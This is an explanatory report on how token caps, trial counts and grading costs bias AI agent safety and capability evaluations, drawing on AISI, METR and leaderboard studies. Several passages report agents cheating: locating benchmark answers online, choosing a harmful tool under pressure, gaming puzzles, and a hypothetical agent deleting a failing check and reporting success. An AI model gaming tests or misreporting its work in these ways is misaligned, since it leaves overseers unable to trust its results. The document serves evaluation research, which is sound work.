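# How compute budgets affect the validity of AI agent safety evaluations

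## What does an agent safety evaluation measure, and what makes it expensive?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to act over many steps. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run safety evaluations to learn whether an agent can do something dangerous, such as breaking into a computer system, and whether it does harmful things that nobody asked for. These tests use a great deal of computing power, which evaluators mostly pay for by the token, a word fragment that the model reads or writes. Nobody can afford to run every test for as long and as often as they would like. Evaluators therefore limit how long an agent may work, how often it attempts each problem and how thoroughly anyone checks the result, and any of these limits can change what the evaluation finds.

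### A login page as a test

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes an example task in which an agent must fix a login page that lets visitors in when they leave the password empty. Suppose an evaluator turns that page into a safety test.

The task is one test case, consisting of a working copy of the website in a fixed starting state and a rule for success or failure. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, manages how much of the earlier work the model can still see, and runs the loop. A different scaffold can make the same model much better or worse at the task, so an evaluator always tests the model and scaffold together. A trial is one attempt at the task, and the transcript is the full record of that attempt, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

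A grader then scores the trial. The grader can be a program that submits an empty password and checks that the site refuses it, a human expert, or a judge, which is a second language model that scores the transcript against written criteria. Anthropic describes programs as fast and cheap, but they may reject a valid solution that nobody foresaw. Judges handle variety better, but they cost more and need checking against human graders. The guide also distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write that it has fixed the login page, but confirming that it did requires checking the state of the website.

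An evaluator can use the same website for both kinds of safety test. A capability evaluation tests what an agent can do when it tries, so the evaluator asks the agent to get past the login and copy a secret string from the account behind it. A behaviour evaluation tests how often an agent does something harmful or forbidden. Here the evaluator asks the agent to repair the site, forbids it from changing the automatic checks on that repair, and counts how often it tampers with them anyway. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) calls this the difference between "can-do" and "would-do".

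Ability and restraint are hard to separate in practice. An agent too weak to find the checks cannot tamper with them, so its clean record is not evidence of restraint. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, therefore pairs every task with a twin that tests only the ability. A task counts towards an agent's safety score only if the agent succeeded in all four trials of the twin. This doubles the number of trials. With 212 tasks, and four safety trials and four ability trials for each, testing one combination of model and scaffold takes 1,696 trials.

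### The bill and the ways to cut it

A simple formula covers most of the cost:

total cost = (tasks × trials per task × cost per trial) + grading + environment

The cost per trial is mainly tokens, plus any hardware the agent uses to run experiments. Environment costs cover the machines that host the test and the labour of building it. Each additional agent in a comparison adds all of these costs again, except the labour of building the environment.

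Running 40 variants of the login task five times each, at $10 per trial, costs $2,000. If a judge costs $1 per transcript and the machines cost $100 in all, the total is $2,300. Dropping 30 of the variants saves $1,500 on trials. Running each variant once instead of five times saves $1,600, and so does a token budget (the largest number of tokens an agent may read and write in one trial) that stops the agent after a fifth of its usual token use. A cheaper judge reduces the cost of grading, and simulated tools or one machine shared by many trials reduce the cost of the environment. Running each variant once and limiting tokens save the same amount but damage the result in different ways, as the arithmetic of bias and variance below shows.

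Researchers sometimes report that they limited an evaluation because of cost. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), a study of how hazards in an agent's surroundings affect its work, ran three of its 16 models only once because of its compute budget. Those three are excluded from every analysis that needs repeated attempts, so the study's conclusions about consistency cover only 13 models. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which covers attack and defence in computer security, capped the dollars per trial to "manage overall costs" and counted every overrun as a failure. Statisticians would call such a trial censored, because a limit stopped it before its outcome was known. Most of the successful models finished well below the cap, which suggests that it had little effect on their results, but it could affect an agent that works slowly much more.

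### Measured costs

The most detailed public cost figures come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton project that runs many agents on the same benchmarks, or fixed sets of tasks. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran 21,730 trials with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or $1.84 per trial. On average, one pass through a benchmark of scientific data analysis cost $13, while one pass through Online Mind2Web, where agents navigate websites, cost more than $450. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 in one scaffold cost $171 and scored two percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 in another scaffold, which cost $1,577.

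Extra computation did not reliably help either. In 21 of 36 comparisons, setting the model to reason for longer gave equal or lower accuracy. The team left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000, so the ranking on that benchmark lacks what was then one of the most expensive models. The live leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*, has since grown to 26,597 trials, and the team has paused adding new models while it measures how consistently agents perform.

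The EvalEval Coalition, a group that studies evaluation practice, collected figures like these in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). PaperBench, in which an agent must reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, is among the most expensive entries. One full pass costs about $9,500 per agent, including roughly $8,000 for the agent's model calls and $1,320 for a judge model to grade its work. Grading with a stronger judge, OpenAI's o1, would cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 in total, which is about twice the cost of the agent's model calls. OpenAI built a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, for groups that cannot afford the full one.

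Almost all of this money pays for a single trial per task. Running eight trials would raise the leaderboard's cost from $40,000 to roughly $320,000, and the cost of one agent's PaperBench result to more than $75,000. An evaluator might want the extra trials because a single trial doesn't show how consistently an agent succeeds. The survey reports that success on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, can fall from 60% on one trial to 25% when the agent has to succeed eight times in a row. Evaluators write pass^k for the chance that all of k trials succeed and pass@k for the chance that at least one does. An agent that gets through the login page in 75% of trials has a pass^3 of 42% and a pass@3 of 98%, and pass@3 is the relevant measure for an attacker who needs to get in only once.

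These figures date from 2025 and early 2026 and come from benchmarks of general ability, not safety. They are not obsolete, even though tokens have become cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that while the price of a given level of performance fell, the cost of running benchmarks stayed flat or rose, partly because evaluators moved to larger models. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass over one software benchmark at more than $2,200 for the most expensive of three recent models. *Video2World* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents turn videos into interactive simulations, reported in October 2026 that a trial cost about $14 with both Claude Opus 5 and Fable-5.1.

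Prices for safety tests are scarcer and vary widely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous skills on behalf of the government. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a hacking trial with a limit of 50 million tokens costs about $10 on average and always less than $60. *SecProbe* (2026), a security test of coding agents, budgeted about $5,000 to run 353 tasks once with nine models in two scaffolds. The experiments for *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, cost $7,973.81, of which only $294 went on machines. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies how much agents can do on their own, spent up to $10,000 on one five-day run in which an agent tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Experiments on graphics processors made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, and METR considers its set-up inefficient.

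| Source | What the money bought | Cost | Cost per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SecProbe* | 353 security tasks, once, 18 agents | about $5,000 (budgeted) | about $0.80 |
| *ORBIT* | 50 trials of a multi-agent coding task | $40.76 | about $0.80 |
| Kapoor and colleagues | 21,730 trials of general ability | about $40,000 | about $1.84 |
| AISI | hacking trials, limit of 50 million tokens | grows with tasks and repeats | about $10 |
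| *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* | PaperBench, 20 papers, one agent | about $9,500 | about $475 |
| METR | one AI research run of five days | up to $10,000 | up to $10,000 |

The cost per trial thus varies by four orders of magnitude, far more than the number of tasks or repeats does. Trials that test whether an agent can carry out long, open-ended work are at the high end of that range, so evaluators have the strongest reason to cut them short.

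Published cost figures also tend to leave out labor. The dollar figures in *Beyond Success Rate* exclude servers and analysts' time. METR also estimates an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent completes at a stated rate such as 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, one such evaluation takes about 1,000 runs, six for each task. The runs should finish in a day, but broken infrastructure, restarts and human review of suspected cheating stretch the work to at least one or two weeks. METR also pays skilled people to do the tasks as a human baseline. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), the METR researcher David Rein said the baselines for the main task set cost tens of thousands of dollars, possibly the low hundreds of thousands, and that creating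 the tasks cost even more. Automation can make tasks cheaper to create. The models behind *SecProbe* write a task for about $0.64, though a cheap task is useful only if it tests what its designer intended.

### Bias and variance

Adding trials reduces error from variance but not error from bias. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds in 5% of trials with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. More trials at two million tokens would measure the 5% rate more precisely but would not reveal the higher one.

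Suppose those are the agent's true success rates on the login page, and the evaluator wants to measure the rate at the larger budget. Ten trials at 50 million tokens will produce three successes on average. The count will fall between one and five in about 92% of such experiments, and in about 3% the agent will fail every trial. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is the square root of 0.3 × 0.7 / 10, or about 14 percentage points. With 1,000 independent trials, it would be 1.4 points.

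If the agent instead gets two million tokens per trial and the evaluator runs 1,000 trials, the scatter almost vanishes, but the estimate settles near 5%, which is 25 points too low. Expected squared error is the sum of squared bias and variance, so the typical error is about 25 points for the thousand short trials and about 14 for the ten long ones. The short trials could consume two billion tokens, compared with 500 million for the long ones. An evaluator can therefore use four times as many tokens and get a less accurate estimate, and the narrow error bar around 5% will make that estimate look more accurate.

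Biases of this size do occur. In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave agents small faulty programs to repair, with and without an enforced token limit. The limit reduced the success rate from 73.5% to 53.5% over 544 runs in each condition, a gap much too large to be chance. With the limit, results also varied about one and a half times as much between repeated runs, partly because success rates near 50% always vary more. The team imposed this limit deliberately, but a lack of money also restricted the study. They had planned to run their main test with a leading commercial model on realistic software problems, but dropped it when no cloud budget was available, so their conclusions rest on two small open models.

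How much an error matters depends on its direction. A wrong "dangerous" result can delay a release, burden users with needless safeguards and, if it happens often, lead people to ignore warnings. But it usually prompts further testing, which can correct it. A wrong "safe" result tends to end the testing. The developer then releases the agent with weak safeguards, and the error may come to light only when it harms other people. Someone who considers a missed danger ten times as bad as a false alarm should add safeguards whenever the chance of danger exceeds one in eleven, which is well below even odds. A "safe" result is also harder to establish, because one genuine break-in proves that the agent can break in, but ten failed attempts don't prove that it can't.

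### The direction of the error

In a capability evaluation, short runs mostly make agents look safer than they are. An agent that would have tried the empty password at step 60 fails if the trial ends at step 40. In AISI's hacking tests, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Overestimates of danger come more often from grading that checks too little. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search their transcripts and found eight cases in which agents had located a benchmark's answers online. A grader that checks only final answers would have counted these as evidence of ability.

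Behaviour evaluations are less predictable, because a limit can make an agent look either more or less safe. The simpler effect is that a short trial gives the agent less opportunity to misbehave. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of agents on long tool-using tasks, traces when 16 unsafe trials went wrong. None did so in the first four turns, so a four-turn test would have recorded all 16 as safe. Three had gone wrong by turn five, half by turn 11, and the last did so at turn 19.

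In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026) used such a limit, four turns, in their main evaluation of 1,072 scenarios, though they did not give cost as the reason. They also ran 180 of the scenarios with ten turns to check whether their results held with a longer limit. Four turns were enough to expose many failures, with 47.1% of trials judged "unsafe" on average. A simulated attacker presses the agent from the first turn, so failures can come early. In one example, the agent closes a building permit in turn three although a fire-safety inspection is still outstanding.

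A tight limit may also provoke unsafe behaviour, even though it leaves less time for it. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, argue that when too few steps remain for every required check, an agent must either fail the task or skip a check. On the login page, an agent that is running out of tokens could delete the failing check and report the repair as finished. Sehwag and colleagues tested for this kind of response by giving agents a safe tool that always returned an error and a harmful one that worked, then adding messages about deadlines, scarce resources and other pressures. Agents chose the harmful tool more often under pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79.0% on their measure.

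Other experiments found the opposite effect or no clear effect. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), where agents could cheat at puzzles such as Wordle, Claude and Gemini cheated less when the prompt raised the stakes. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) report a preregistered test of whether pressure increases cheating. The effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and two Claude models in the study never cheated.

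The evidence that short tests miss misbehaviour is stronger than the evidence that limits pressure agents into it, because agents have misbehaved after the point where a shorter test would have stopped. The evidence for pressure comes mainly from messages about scarcity, which differ from a limit in the evaluator's software. A limit that the agent does not know about can cut a trial short but can hardly make the agent hurry. Some evaluators do announce the limit. Rein told AXRP, for example, that METR's scaffold informs models of their token limit. Nabi and colleagues compared announced limits with silent ones and found no benefit from the announcement, but they counted successful repairs, not broken rules. To learn which effect dominates in their own behaviour test, evaluators would have to run some trials at a larger limit and some without telling the agent that a limit exists.

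## How do token caps change the capability an evaluation reports?

A token cap does not lower the capability an evaluation reports if every trial that would eventually succeed does so before reaching the cap. If some trials would have succeeded later, the evaluation understates capability, and the final score does not show by how much. Evaluators can partly estimate the shortfall from existing trials by checking how many tokens each successful trial used before it succeeded.

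### The capability curve

A capability curve shows the success rate at every number of tokens up to the cap. At a token count t, its height is

S(t) = (trials solved within t tokens) ÷ (all trials)

Suppose an agent makes five attempts to get past the login page from the previous section, with a cap of 10 million tokens per attempt. The table shows how each attempt would count under that cap and under a smaller one.

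| Trial | What the agent does | Cap of 2.5 million | Cap of 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breaks in after 0.4 million tokens | success | success |
| 2 | breaks in after 1.5 million | success | success |
| 3 | breaks in after 6 million | censored | success |
| 4 | gives up after 3 million | censored | failure |
| 5 | is still working at 10 million | censored | censored |

The curve stays at zero until 0.4 million tokens, where it rises to 20%. It reaches 40% at 1.5 million and 60% at 6 million, then stays flat. An evaluator with a cap of 2.5 million would have reported 40%.

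The formula counts censored trials as failures, so it gives a lower bound on the success rate with unlimited tokens. Counting them all as successes gives an upper bound. For these five trials, the bounds are 60% and 80% with the larger cap. With the smaller cap they are 40% and 100%, a range too wide to be very informative. Readers can calculate this range only if the evaluator publishes the number of censored trials along with the success rate.

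The curve can never fall as the token cap rises, because a trial that has been solved stays counted as solved. This works for a break-in, where one success is enough, but less well for tasks where an agent may find a good answer and then spoil it, because the curve won't show that the answer got worse.

Evaluators can read the results for small caps off a set of long trials, which takes much less compute than running new trials at each cap. *Beyond Success Rate* used this method for its security tasks and did not tell the agents their cost or token budgets, so a lower cap would not have changed what they did before reaching it. The method is less reliable when agents know their budget. In a review of ways to measure ability, METR (2026) notes that someone who expects to work for a day chooses a different strategy from someone who expects to work for a week, though nobody knows how large this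 effect is for agents.

METR found that some scores for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, and several other models jumped at the very end of the curve of score against token use, because the scaffold reminded the agent to submit its work when tokens were running out. With a lower cap, the reminder would have come earlier, so the curve probably understates what those models would have scored at lower caps.

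### The AI Security Institute's study

AISI's *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) has the widest comparison of capability curves, covering 12 models on seven benchmarks. Its main experiment used three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026.

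The six models attempted five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (advanced mathematics problems), HealthBench (medical advice), and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields). The team also used existing data from two of AISI's hacking tests. Ten models had attempted a suite of 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find a hidden string, and five had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company's network.

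In the main experiment, each model attempted each task five times in each of two conditions. In one condition, the agent learned after every answer whether it was correct, and the trial ended at the first correct answer. In the other, it learned only that its answer had been saved. With 398 tasks, this came to 23,880 trials. The hacking tests used only a version of the feedback condition.

A model can see only a limited amount of text at once, so raising the token cap would not have been enough on its own. When the visible part of a trial passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model, a technique called context compaction. Agents could also submit up to 999 answers per trial, whereas published evaluations that state a limit usually allow one. To prevent endless repetition, a judge ended the trial if it judged at least three answers in a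 row to be equivalent.

The team then compared the success rate at its own cap with the rate at the budget typical of published evaluations. Where typical budgets covered a range, the team used the top of it.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
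| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column is the gain divided by the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which the budget increased. This adjustment matters most for TerminalBench, which gained 1.3 points to FrontierMath's 11.7, but with only 37% more tokens. For an equal proportional increase, TerminalBench gained nearly as much as FrontierMath and more than Humanity's Last Exam. Such a narrow range doesn't support extrapolating far, but the gain was small in large part because the starting budget was close to the cap. HealthBench is flat even after the adjustment, since 625 times as many tokens added only a third of a point.

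The 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is less reliable than it looks, because on 12 tasks it amounts to 1.4 tasks. The study also reports a spread of ±11.0 points around that gain and ±10.4 around the gain on Humanity's Last Exam, so the averages are a poor guide to any one model's gain.

Little is known about whether evaluators chose the typical budgets to save money. AISI says in general terms that limits keep tests affordable and comparable. But McFadyen and colleagues reviewed 61 published sources of scores on these benchmarks and found that 42 gave no token limit and 34 did not state the number of trials per task. When a source omits the token limit, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a small token budget.

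### Two figures for software tasks

AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a shorter account of this research, reports that raising the budget from one million to 10 million tokens improved performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. The gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points are much smaller mostly because they are measured from 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, which leaves out nearly all of the improvement between one million and 10 million.

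For TerminalBench, 7.3 million tokens is also a high estimate of common practice. The benchmark limits time, not tokens, and its limits range from 10 minutes to 3.3 hours depending on the task. McFadyen and colleagues converted these limits to tokens by checking how many their own agents had used when each limit was reached, which gave about 0.9 million for the shortest limit and 7.3 million for the longest. But the median limit is 15 minutes, so on at least half of the tasks the official limit probably stops an agent closer to one million tokens than to seven. An evaluator who follows the official rules could therefore miss far more than 1.3 points.

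The 25% is probably a relative increase, not 25 percentage points. AISI gives a similar figure for Humanity's Last Exam, about 22% when the budget rises from one million to five million tokens. The full study found a gain of 11.9 points from 64,000 to five million tokens. If success rates never fall as the budget grows, the gain from one million to five million can't exceed 11.9 points, so the 22% must be relative unless the two averages cover different models. On TerminalBench, where the average success rate was 66% at 10 million tokens, a relative increase of 25% would mean about 13 points. Stopping at one million tokens would then lower the measured success rate about as much on software tasks as on FrontierMath.

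### When has a curve levelled off?

If a curve is flat by the time it reaches the cap, a somewhat higher cap would probably change little. McFadyen and colleagues measure this by the gain over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [S(cap) − S(cap ÷ 2)] ÷ log₁₀(2)

Dividing the gain from the last doubling by log₁₀(2), about 0.3, gives g, the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. If the success rate rises from 58% at five million tokens to 60% at 10 million, g is 6.6 points. The team calls growth weak when g is below one point, meaning the last doubling added less than 0.3 points.

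By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the capture-the-flag suite at 50 million. Every model had levelled off on HealthBench by 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck at a low level and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

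These verdicts can depend on very few trials. With 100 tasks and five trials per task, two late successes can lift g above one point, and on FrontierMath one is enough. The evidence that scores on a benchmark are still rising is therefore much stronger when they rise for every model, as on TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag suite, than when they rise for only some models.

A curve can also level off because a rule other than the token cap ends the trials. On SWE-Bench Pro with feedback, 68.7% of trials ended in success, 31.0% ended because the agent kept repeating an answer, and only 0.3% reached the cap. A higher cap could have changed almost nothing, because nearly all of the unsolved trials stopped before reaching it. The flat curve shows that these agents stopped producing new answers in this scaffold, but the same models might still solve more tasks in a better one.

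On TerminalBench, by contrast, 65.8% of trials with feedback succeeded and 13.2% reached the token cap. The bounds from the login example put the success rate without a cap between 66% and 79%, if the rule about repeated answers stayed in place.

That rule matters because allowing further answers raised the success rate over the first answer alone by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, 10.4 on TerminalBench and between 14 and 17 on the other three benchmarks. HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro gained almost nothing from tokens beyond the typical budget but about 14 points from further answers. An evaluation with a large token budget but a single submission can therefore still underestimate an agent's capability.

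Feedback made the biggest difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without it. Whether a safety test should provide feedback depends on what the agent could find out in reality. A person breaking into a website can see whether the attempt worked, so it is realistic to tell the agent whether its attempt worked. An agent answering an open-ended expert question usually has no such check.

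The scoring is also generous because it gives credit if any of a model's answers is correct. Scoring only the first or last answer in the condition without feedback lowered success rates on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. Success rates on SWE-Bench Pro did not change, because models that found a correct solution kept it.

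### One long trial or several short ones

An evaluator can spend 10 million tokens on one long trial or on ten independent trials of one million each. In the invented login trials, the agent succeeded within one million tokens 20% of the time and within 10 million 60% of the time. If these were its true rates, one long trial would have a 60% chance of success, while ten short trials would have an 89% chance of at least one success. But if every break-in needed at least 1.5 million tokens, all ten short trials would fail.

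In AISI's data, McFadyen and colleagues treated each benchmark's token cap as a total budget and compared using it all on one trial with splitting it across ten. Splitting it raised the chance of at least one success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50.1% to 78.4% on HealthBench, where they counted any score above the median as a success. Neither benchmark involves tools or a lasting environment, so starting over loses little progress.

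The other three benchmarks require the agent to build on its earlier work, and the gains were only 2.8 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6.3 on TerminalBench. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten short trials outscored one long trial only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short trials than with one long trial.

Several independent attempts sometimes make better use of tokens than one long trial. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studied open-ended tasks on which a solution can keep improving. Agents improved quickly at first, then more slowly, and eventually fell behind what the same tokens achieved in independent attempts, while human contestants kept improving at an increasing rate. joelbkr, in *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, also observes that single attempts usually level off, but argues that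 a scaffold could avoid this by launching many shorter ones. An evaluator who wants to know the most that a given budget can achieve therefore has to try both one long attempt and many short ones. Using many attempts is straightforward for a break-in, because anyone can recognise the one that worked, but for a medical question someone still has to pick the right answer from among them.

### Why caps cut off the longest tasks first

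Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens. AISI compared the time a skilled human needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any tested agent needed to solve it. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks and 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks. The relationship follows a power law, which has the form

tokens needed = c × (human time)^a

A token cap can make an agent fail long tasks without changing its scores on short ones. AISI estimates that the exponent a is roughly 0.7 to 1.0. If it is 1.0, an agent needs twice as many tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long. Suppose an agent needs one million tokens for each hour of human work. A cap of 2.5 million is more than enough for a one-hour task, but an eight-hour task needs eight million, so the agent fails it however capable it is.

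The size of the exponent is less certain than the direction of the relationship. AISI also offers a rule of thumb in which an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a human a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. From a minute to an hour, tokens rise roughly a thousandfold while human time rises only 60-fold, which is faster than an exponent of at most 1.0 allows. The figures would fit better if the exponent described how human time grows with tokens, rather than how tokens grow with human time. AISI has yet to publish the paper behind these figures. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved, so they omit any task that needs more tokens than the evaluators allowed. This could make token use appear to grow more slowly with task length than it does.

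*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, a related paper by AISI researchers Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, explains why the overall curves look so smooth by examining the curves for individual tasks. Successful trials on any one task tend to need similar numbers of tokens, so the task's curve resembles a steep S. The agent almost never succeeds below a certain budget, and its success rate climbs quickly above it. This climb happens at different budgets for different tasks, so averaging the curves produces the steady rise that AISI observed in its hacking tests, where each doubling of tokens added about the same number of points.

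If an agent needs around 20 million tokens to solve a task, a hundred runs capped at two million tokens each will produce about a hundred failures. Jorgensen and colleagues conclude that evaluators will have to keep lengthening individual trials, although they also see ways to learn more from short ones.

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Redwood Research gives two reasons an agent may use more tokens. The task may be longer, just as a person spends more hours on a bigger job, or the agent may need extra tokens to succeed at a task near the limit of its ability. Redwood expects cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, then much faster as the agent approaches that limit. This is a hypothesis, illustrated with invented data, but it suggests that token caps hide both ordinary work that an agent could finish cheaply by human standards and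 successes that would require a great deal of money.

### Time horizons in hacking tests

The best evidence that caps can mislead a safety evaluation comes from hacking tests. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, each ran part of their private test collections with much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per trial, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both found that success rates kept rising as budgets grew, and that models released in November 2025 used the extra budget better than earlier models. Agents solved roughly 8% of AISI's tasks only after using between 10 million and 50 million tokens, which would be about six tasks in a suite of 71. AISI cautions that it ran enough trials to show the effect of larger budgets but too few to estimate success rates precisely.

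The effect on time horizons is larger, because horizons depend on the long tasks that caps cut off. AISI reports horizons at a success rate of 80%. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to about four hours. At the frontier, the horizon rose from about two hours to about 14 hours, according to AISI.

The 14-hour figure is best read as "longer than these tasks can measure". AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* lists the longest task in the suite at 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Most of these lengths are experts' estimates of how long a human would need, not measured times. AISI also wrote there that without the lower cap, success rates were too high to calculate horizons. It later obtained 14 hours with a penalised fit, a statistical method that restrains extreme estimates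 when an agent solves nearly every task. The rise from 40 minutes to four hours is firmer evidence, because both values lie well within the range of task lengths.

The cap also affects how fast the frontier seems to move. With 2.5 million tokens per trial, AISI had estimated that horizons doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The technology news site The Decoder reports that these results imply doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the higher cap and 67 to 91 days with the lower one. At the midpoints of those ranges, horizons would grow about 280-fold in a year with the higher cap and about 25-fold with the lower one. Neither trend supports a forecast, because each is based on few models and the faster one relies on horizons near or beyond the length of the longest task.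 Still, the choice of cap would greatly change a government's estimate of how quickly it must strengthen its defences.

AISI's stated reason for the lower cap of 2.5 million tokens was to keep results comparable over time, not to save money, and it acknowledged that the cap understates what models can do. The cap had little effect on the strongest models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in every trial within 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and solved the sixth in every trial once AISI removed the cap. For models like these, adding longer tasks would improve the suite more than raising the cap.

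In one such task, The Last Ones, the agent has to steal data from a protected database through a chain of 32 steps, including exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. With up to 100 million, a later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten trials and GPT-5.5 in three of ten.

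A cap of 10 million tokens would have changed the conclusion here as well as the score. An evaluator would have seen no completed attacks and might have reported that no available model could carry one out alone. A count of completed steps would have given some warning, because it records partial progress. Even a completed attack does not show that the agent could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network is small and undefended and the agent starts with access to it.

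### Do newer models gain more from extra tokens?

If newer models make better use of large budgets, a fixed cap will understate progress more with each generation. McFadyen and colleagues checked for this by splitting progress into three parts. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two trials, reliability is how often it solves those tasks, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs for them. Newer models had greater reach on all six benchmarks the team could analyse this way, greater reliability on five, and significantly greater efficiency on four.

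The evidence that newer models have steeper curves is more mixed. The team measured how fast success rates rose with tokens once a model had begun to solve tasks, and correlated this with release date. A correlation of 1 would mean that every newer model had a steeper curve than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag suite, 0.60 for both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, 0.20 for SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

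The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* also found that the largest useful budget has grown over time. But it found no consistent trend in the gain per token, and performance levelled off in every release period. These findings are compatible with AISI's if the steepening occurs only in certain kinds of work. Hacking is one of them, so evaluators of dangerous capabilities have more reason to worry about old token caps than evaluators of medical advice do. AISI also found that progress was uneven within a benchmark, with newer models doing worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks.

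### Where more tokens did not help

METR's software tests are the main evidence that higher caps can make little difference. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed 32 million tokens per trial, its highest budget until then, and saw only modest gains beyond five million. Part of that budget made up for a scaffold that used more tokens per action, so the 32 million cap is not directly comparable with AISI's caps.

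METR (2026) ran a more direct test with Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold. The capability curve had not clearly levelled off at the original cap of eight million tokens, so METR quadrupled the cap. The preliminary time horizon barely changed, which means the original cap had little effect on the score and did not change the conclusion.

AISI takes METR's results as a sign that its own findings on hacking may not apply to all software work. Another possible explanation is that METR tested older models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, both from November 2025. The later models in AISI's study gained more from additional tokens on TerminalBench. Until someone repeats METR's test with current models, its results show only that a cap of several million tokens was enough for two models on one set of tasks.

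A curve can also rise when the agent has made no real improvement. In METR's experiments on speeding up the training of a small language model, the curves for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 rose as the agents spent more money. But when METR measured the agents' final programs again, the programs were no faster than the one the agents had started with. Training times vary from run to run, so a curve that records the best result so far will rise by luck alone if the agent takes enough measurements. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements. Capture-the-flag tasks are much less prone to this problem because they are scored on whether the agent finds a hidden string, which doesn't depend on a noisy measurement.

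The Holistic Agent Leaderboard found that longer reasoning often failed to raise accuracy. This is a good reason not to assume that a model should think for as long as possible at each step, but it is not evidence that evaluators can safely stop trials early. Reasoning effort affects every step an agent takes, so changing it can turn a success into a failure. Raising the token cap changes nothing before the point where the old cap would have ended the trial, provided that the agent does not know about the cap. AISI's main experiment does not show how reasoning effort and token caps interact, because it kept reasoning effort high throughout and allowed up to 16,000 reasoning tokens each time the agent called the model.

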